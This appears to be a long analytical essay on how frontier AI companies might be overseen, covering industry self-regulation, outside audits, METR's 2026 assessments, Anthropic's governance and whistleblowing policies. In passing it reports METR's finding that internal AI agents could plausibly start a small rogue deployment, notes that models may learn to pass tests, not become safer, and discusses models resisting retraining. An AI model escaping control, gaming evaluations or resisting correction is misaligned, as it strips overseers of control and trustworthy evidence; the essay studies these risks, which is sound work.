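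The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of work companies had to do but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets, and could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

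A member of the association's board, which consisted of chemical executives, described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed themselves once a year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. The association did not require outside verification, and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

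King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members improved faster than other companies, using figures on toxic emissions that US factories had to report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

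In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with higher emissions for their size and line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because membership offered some protection from criticism. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, but members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

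King and Lenox were cautious about this finding. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the programme did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may also have reported their pollution more accurately, which would have made them look worse.

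Their explanation has a clear parallel in AI. A fisherman who overfishes eventually catches less, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly through the industry's reputation. The trade association could therefore help its members by changing public opinion, even if their factories polluted as much as before. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

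AI companies might also buy checks that reassure people without restraining anyone much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mild programme prevents harm of 40, costs 5 and takes away freedom that company leaders value at 1. A company that bears a fifth of the harm would save 8 and give up 6, so it would pay for the programme. The same company would reject the thorough check that prevents harm of 100. If the incentive argument is right, weak oversight should therefore be common, and a company's willingness to pay for it is little evidence that the company would accept anything stronger.

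King and Lenox contrasted the chemical programme with one in nuclear power, which an earlier study had found highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and a government regulator backed its programme. The industry's own body twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much harder than nuclear companies did.

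The chemical industry later strengthened Responsible Care. According to King, it changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and set up a way to discipline companies that fell short. He thought the changes were helping. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found that outside certification, mandatory from 2005, had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that adding an outside verifier to a voluntary programme may not be enough.

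Anyone trying to repeat this work for AI would struggle to find the data. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made every large factory report its emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of how AI companies use their models internally.

### Who bears the harm

Companies sometimes pay to have their own leaders checked. Investors expect outside audits of the accounts and a board that can dismiss the chief executive, and both are common.

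Investors support these checks because they lose money when managers inflate profits or steal. They can leave D out of the calculation because the leaders' loss of freedom doesn't affect them. In the invented example, investors who could overrule the leaders would buy developer oversight too, since it costs the company 10 and saves it 20. A founder who owns a tenth of the company has less reason to support it, because he gets a tenth of the savings and bears a tenth of the cost but gives up his own freedom in full.

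This suggests that the important distinction may be between harm to those who pay and harm to everyone else. But AI companies also police customers who harm strangers, so this can't be the only distinction, and the two distinctions are more useful together.

| Whose conduct | Harm mainly to the company and its investors | Harm mainly to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' | Copying a model through distillation: companies police it | Romance scams and covert propaganda: companies police them |
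| The company's own | False accounts: investors pay for audits | An executive's secret political campaign: few outside checks |

Harm to outsiders sometimes hurts investors too. If the public found out about an executive's secret campaign, the company could lose customers and face prosecution, so a far-sighted investor might want a check to prevent it. But investors would be hurt only if someone discovered the campaign. If it stayed secret and helped elect a government friendly to the company, they might even profit.

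Investors may also want some of the freedom that the leaders want. A check that delays a new model by three months costs them revenue. They have a strong reason to stop an executive from stealing from the company, but a much weaker reason to slow down one who makes them money by putting other people at risk.

### Customers who want proof

Customers could give companies another reason to accept oversight. If proof of good conduct brought in new business, that gain would count alongside the harm avoided on the left side of the rule. In the first invented example, the company would agree to developer oversight if the proof were worth more than 20 to it. The threshold would be 35 in the more concentrated industry.

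*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far this kind of demand might go. In its scenario, one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it has a reason to make the model safer because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

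The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it bargains with each agency over the price and the agencies keep part of the benefit of a safer model. The agencies, which suffer from the accidents, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with each other.

Tsoy left out catastrophic risks and modelled harm to paying customers. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead travellers, but it has little reason to pay for proof that the provider's executives aren't using an unreleased model to influence an election. A bank that sends confidential records to an AI company has more reason to pay for checks on the company's staff, who could misuse those records. Customers like this could create demand for some kinds of developer oversight.

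Insurers might help for a similar reason. They would have to pay for an accident, and they can demand an inspection before offering cover. But a company needs insurance only against harm it would otherwise have to pay for. If the law leaves victims to bear most of the losses, the company has little to insure.

Proving good conduct may also be less of a burden for some companies than for others. Leaders who do not want to misuse their models give up less when they let someone watch, perhaps only some time and a few secrets. These companies could volunteer first, and customers could begin to treat a refusal as a bad sign. This would put pressure on the rest, provided that a badly run company could not get the same certificate. King and Lenox feared that Responsible Care had become a "smoke screen" because membership made good and bad companies look alike.

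Even if the certificate were demanding, the leading companies with the most to hide would be the last to apply. Customers could punish them only by switching to another company, and many would probably stay if the company that refused had the best model.

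## The view that invited outside assessors can check them

Some researchers expect AI companies to voluntarily let outsiders examine them, because customers, insurers, investors and governments want proof that the companies are safe. Several companies invited assessors in 2026, which provides some evidence of how much scrutiny they will accept.

### The demand for proof

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supplies all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Publishing more information would be of limited help, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor could see those details in confidence and publish a conclusion.

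Outside audits would save customers money. A hospital can't investigate the developer of every model it might buy, and having hundreds of hospitals try separately would be wasteful when one audit could serve them all. An audit might also protect the hospital in court. The law hasn't settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, but a buyer that relied on a recognised audit could at least show that it took some care.

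Insurers need data on risks before they can price them, and some now refuse to cover any harm from AI. Governments could demand audits from companies that want public contracts. The companies themselves might learn of a fault before it caused an expensive accident.

Brundage and colleagues also think audits would fix a problem with competition. A careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety, and audits would let buyers tell the two apart. But as long as only some companies take part, those companies bear costs that the others avoid.

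All this depends on whether buyers can recognise a good audit. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, businesses that use AI said they needed independent assurance but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. A company selling to such customers has reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme illustrates the risk.

The people making the case also have an interest in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, all of which assess AI systems or could expect work from a boom in auditing. They know the subject well, but they are not neutral judges of the demand for auditing.

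### Four levels of assurance

Under the proposal, an auditor would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how managers make decisions about safety. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An executive's covert election campaign would presumably count as misuse, although Brundage and colleagues give cyberattacks as their example.

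The proposal grades audits by how much they can establish, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 gives auditors more access to private information, relies less on the company's word and covers more of the organisation. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

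Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. This matters a great deal for insider misuse, because the people under suspicion might control which records exist and which employees the auditor meets. Auditors who take some of the company's statements on trust can find careless work and honest mistakes, but a chief executive would have a fair chance of hiding deliberate misuse from them.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who leave an AI company would have to wait before working for an auditor, and vice versa. A new non-profit would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the accountants who audit listed companies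 in the US. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, so even this largely private system would depend on some public authority.

### Certificates that limit lawsuits

Dean Ball, one of the 48 authors, had earlier proposed a more definite reward. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning civil lawsuits for damages, when customers misused their models. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

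Legal protection could be worth a lot to a company like OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. In the previous section's invented example, a certificate worth more than 20 would make the company accept developer oversight.

The same protection would weaken the company's incentive to police its users. In that example, user oversight saved the company 20 and cost it 10. If the certificate removed more than half of the company's share of the harm, user oversight would save the company less than it cost. The certifier would then have to require monitoring that the company used to do willingly.

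Someone cheated by a scammer in Cambodia could no longer sue the certified company whose chatbot the scammer used, and could sue the scammer only in theory. Insurers would also have less liability to cover, and so less reason to inspect anyone, which undercuts part of Brundage and colleagues' case.

Ball's protection from lawsuits covers misuse by customers, so an executive's own misconduct could still lead to a lawsuit. Certification might make that misconduct easier to detect, depending on what the certifier had to examine. Developers would also choose their own certifiers, who might be lenient to win clients. The government's power to revoke certifiers' licences is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the government notices the leniency.

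A related California bill, SB 813, would create a state commission on AI safety standards and have independent organisations certify companies that volunteer. The state Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on July 1.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best test so far of what companies will accept. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving.

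The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its secrets could become public. METR published a report on all four in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under earlier agreements, METR had needed approval for certain reports.

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

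This was developer oversight of a kind that hardly existed a year earlier. METR looked at models that customers could not use, and at the companies' conduct as well as the models' abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company were more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale.

However, METR was studying what AI agents might do against the company's wishes, not what executives might do with the same agents. A company's leaders want to know if they are losing control of their own systems, so they give up little by allowing an assessment of that risk. They have much less reason to welcome an assessment of the danger they might pose themselves.

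METR was unusually frank about the other limits. Any company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether other companies started and dropped out. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the companies that remained might look better than the industry as a whole.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

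METR depends on good relations with the companies, and wrote that this had affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, though a careful editor might cut such a claim anyway. METR also acknowledged that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This admission is more damaging because customers need comparisons to reward the safest company.

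METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR had expected the risk to grow within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of December 5, no second report on the four companies appeared on METR's home page or in its *Updates* list. That list also omits the first report, so the absence of a second one there is weak evidence that none was published.

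### Assessors inside Anthropic

By the autumn METR was working much more closely with one of the four, Anthropic. Dario Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive that access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it kept the right to require some redactions.

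In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

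Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, particularly for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement where they would normally look at the data. METR was at least allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings.

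METR spent over eleven weeks on the work, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

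Even this limited access revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, it had published a report stating that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

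METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, when it wrote that the section on the same subject in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

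An assessor who needs a company's cooperation can therefore still contradict it in public, and METR has done so more than once. But the terms of its work vary a lot. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, though it removed nothing and they expected different terms in future.

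| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies (May) | Strongest internal models and private information | Redact its own private information |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The model, for ten working days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto the review |
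| Study of research speed (November) | Internal data, and interviews with staff | Redact private information |

The October review began under an older agreement, so progress was steadier than the order of publication suggests. But each set of terms came from a contract, and the next contract could have worse terms.

### Who pays the auditor

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm it chose as an evaluator in September. Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

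Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work directly while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has more staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it has a valuable relationship to protect.

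An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can go. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and studied 473 factories. They left 240 under the usual system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

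Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

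The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both the audit and the company's conduct. It can't show which reform mattered most, because the economists introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund might achieve much less by itself.

AI also lacks several conditions that held in Gujarat. The law required the audits, so a factory couldn't quietly withdraw, and the regulator could punish violations. There were enough auditors to assign at random. If only two or three organisations can assess a frontier developer, assigning them at random changes little.

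Pollution is also easier to measure. An inspector can return to a chimney, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. No comparable instrument can measure whether a company's leaders are misusing its models, or whether its agents might escape control. A second team could still repeat a sample of an AI evaluator's tests or interviews, and this may be the easiest part of the Gujarat design for AI companies to copy.

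The experiment bears less directly on METR, which is funded by donations. METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. It also needs access, and a company that can withdraw access has some of the influence that a Gujarati factory had over the auditor it paid. Central payment would not remove that influence unless the company also lost the power to withdraw access.

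### The shortage of trusted evaluators

Demand for evaluators rose quickly in 2026. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere wanted to make audits compulsory. Few organisations could do the work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quoted someone at METR who called it and similar groups "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". These groups were struggling to build tests fast enough, or even to read and answer all the companies' safety claims.

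Money is becoming less of an obstacle. In late 2025, METR (2025) was looking for about $5 million for each of its main areas of work. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest much more, with each company averaging at least $200 million a year. But training people to understand frontier models takes time, and most people who already understand them have worked for AI companies or know someone who does.

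This makes independence hard to judge. METR drew criticism in September after it investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR, and critics complained of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

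*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but banks have no power to remove those supervisors.

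The complaint about authority is the most serious of these, because neither more staff nor stricter rules on friendships would let METR stop a model's release or compel an executive to hand over records. More staff could fix the second problem. METR's record of contradicting Anthropic suggests that social ties have not made it deferential, although outsiders cannot know what it would have written without them.

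The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would let each see a competitor's secrets. Consulting firms and defence contractors are less close to AI researchers, but they have more clients to please. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing tests focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model writes insecure code.

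Some evaluators doubt that the science is ready for audits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made this argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She called the study of how humans might lose control of AI "nascent" and noted that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. When models do well on tests of their behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training has made them safer or just taught them to pass. She wanted companies to publish more of the evidence, because a field can't develop standards if it relies on opaque judgement.

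Cotra's argument is a problem for private audits in particular. An accountant can examine secret books and publish a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to read such books. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so their readers need to see the evidence. The material Anthropic removed in November was mostly evidence of this kind.

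## The view that companies can bind themselves

Outside assessors can find a problem at an AI company, but they can't make anyone fix it. Some companies have tried to bind themselves by letting people with no financial stake choose directors, setting up channels for staff to report wrongdoing, training models to refuse certain orders, and publishing promises about when they would stop.

The best argument for such limits is that a company can adopt them before it has any reason to break them. A founder with good intentions may worry about what investors, competitors or a successor will want in five years, and can give some power away now. Under the rule set out earlier, such a founder puts a low value on the freedom lost, so developer oversight requires little sacrifice. Companies also know their own models better than a legislature does, and can act sooner. Twelve of them published safety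 frameworks, which are policies on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU and California now refer to these frameworks in their own rules.

The strength of a self-imposed limit depends on who can change it and who can enforce it. If only the company's leaders can do either, the limit is little more than a statement of what they currently intend.

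### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the company's five classes of stock divide control. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders own through a joint company. That share earns no money and new stock can't dilute it, so the founders can give away nearly all their other shares without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in the filing that public shareholders would usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

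The main exception is the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one other share, which never expires and elects a majority of the directors. The founders' share elects the rest. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and a board can normally dismiss the chief executive, so the trust is a real limit on the founders.

Shortly before the filing, the trust had less control than this suggests. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. If the board split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

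It is less clear who could take away the trust's power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the trust's design includes "failsafe" provisions that let large majorities of shareholders change it. But loops found no such provision in the company's charter, so any way around the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust if employees sided with them.

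The founders' control could also end, because their share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

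The trust is independent and has power, but it depends on Anthropic for information. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the company gave the trust its reports on what new models could do and how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic's own staff write those reports. If an executive used an unreleased model for a covert election campaign, the trustees would learn of it only if someone at Anthropic noticed and told them.

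Nobody else is in a good position to enforce the structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where it is registered, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so people the company harms can't sue on that ground.

### OpenAI's board

In November 2023, a non-profit board that answered to no shareholders controlled OpenAI. On November 17 it used that power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

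The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But an AI company is worth little without its researchers, and they could leave. The directors also published almost no evidence against him, so people outside the company had little reason to take their side. The episode is also relevant to Anthropic if its founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the business. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the company dropped that part of the plan. The non-profit's control survived partly because public officials could have enforced it.

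The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Foundation held shares valued at about $130 billion and will receive more if the company's valuation reaches a certain level. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the business. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the board can reverse management's decisions, which is more than most companies' boards promise to do. However, the Foundation funds its charitable work with wealth that depends on the company's success, so its directors would shrink their own budget if they halted a profitable model.

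Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a company can drop a limit that nobody is watching. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025. Meta and Google DeepMind have no structure of this kind.

### Reporting channels

A board that wants to restrain an executive usually has to hear about the problem from an employee. The law protects some of these employees, and companies have their own policies. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. Google and Meta described theirs mainly in answers to the institute's survey.

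The Future of Life Institute rated the policies on 29 points, scoring each from 0 to 10 and giving 0 where it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company averaged more than 1. These four averages are close, but the policies differ on points that matter if the suspect is an executive.

| What the policy offers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
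|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous contact in both directions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| An update on the investigation within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| A right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Monitoring for retaliation afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

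Anthropic's zero for executives may be a little harsh. In its 2025 framework, the company promised a way to take reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, to board members, though it did not mention the chief executive. Anthropic's published policy is also mainly about breaches of the framework, which deals with catastrophic risks, so an employee who found evidence of a covert election campaign might not be sure that the policy applied.

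All the companies scored worst on checking whether their whistleblowing systems work. None publishes how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or how often people suffer retaliation. Without those figures, an employee has to guess how safe it is to report a concern, and outsiders can't tell a well-run channel from an unused one.

A company's conduct can also contradict its policy. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024, and the institute found no public reports of retaliation at the company. This is encouraging, but there could also be no public reports at a company where staff were too frightened to report anything.

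### Rules trained into the model

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls Claude's constitution, a document it uses to train its main models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) quotes its rule that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

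People who want to seize power illegitimately have always needed helpers, and some of them may refuse or tell others. An executive with a capable enough model might need very few. If the model refuses, it preserves some of the protection that human helpers provided. A model could be better at refusing than a human colleague in one way, because it has no salary or career to lose.

One objection is that Anthropic writes the rule, trains the model on it and decides whether the training worked, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the rule. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that this makes the word "constitution" misleading, because in a state different people write, enforce and interpret the law.

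Anthropic can also change the text. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve amendments. He accepts that it is too early to make the text hard to change, since Anthropic expects parts of it to look wrong later. He would at least like the company to consult its main author, Amanda Askell, and the latest Claude model on every change, and to announce publicly if it overrules either of them.

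Mowshowitz also sees a practical obstacle to secret changes to the constitution. People have discussed it so widely that future models will encounter it in their training data, so a later Claude would probably know if Anthropic had changed the rules. But it may still follow the new rules.

A tension in the constitution limits the promise further. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the company's decisions to correct, retrain or shut it down. This is reasonable because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, and a model that resists correction could be very dangerous. But it means that Claude may refuse an illegitimate order and must then accept retraining by the people who gave it. The constitution gives the final say on safety to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes", which might exclude an executive acting alone. Claude would have to judge whether an executive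 was acting alone, probably from information the executive had supplied.

The rule also doesn't cover every model. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" versions of Claude and has other models for specialised uses. A spokesperson said models for the US military would not necessarily have the same constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder note that in later court filings, Anthropic described its government models as less likely to refuse requests that it would prohibit for civilians. Anthropic's own tests with influence campaigns suggest that research versions without the usual refusals are another gap.

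The rule is therefore most useful against insiders who can use a standard version of Claude but can't retrain or replace it. That probably describes most of Anthropic's staff, and stopping them is worthwhile. The rule is much weaker against the few people who control training.

Abiri's broader complaint is that the public had no say in the values. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, and the model trained on it showed less social bias and performed equally well on other tests. Abiri found no trace of this experiment in the 2026 constitution. Public input could make the rules more legitimate, but Anthropic would still do the training, so someone independent would also have to check the result.

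OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, and lists human control among its basic principles. The other seven companies in the index had published nothing similar by June 2026, although Meta had promised to.

### Scores for safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are among the most detailed promises that companies make about their own conduct. Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from work on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They gave equal weight to how a company looks for risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who is in charge.

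A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not address and 100% on one where its commitment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a smaller Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The largest gap was in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices added up to 75%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices that other companies already use.

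The standard was deliberately demanding, and a young industry was bound to do badly against it. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that finished third.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for these risks. It also promised that outsiders would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. OpenAI had a strong group of safety advisers, but its leaders could make decisions without them. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. METR has since negotiated some freedom to publish in individual contracts.

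Most frameworks cover two to four dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control. Deliberate misuse by the company's leaders is not usually one of them. A company could therefore score 100% and still have no rule against an executive's secret campaign.

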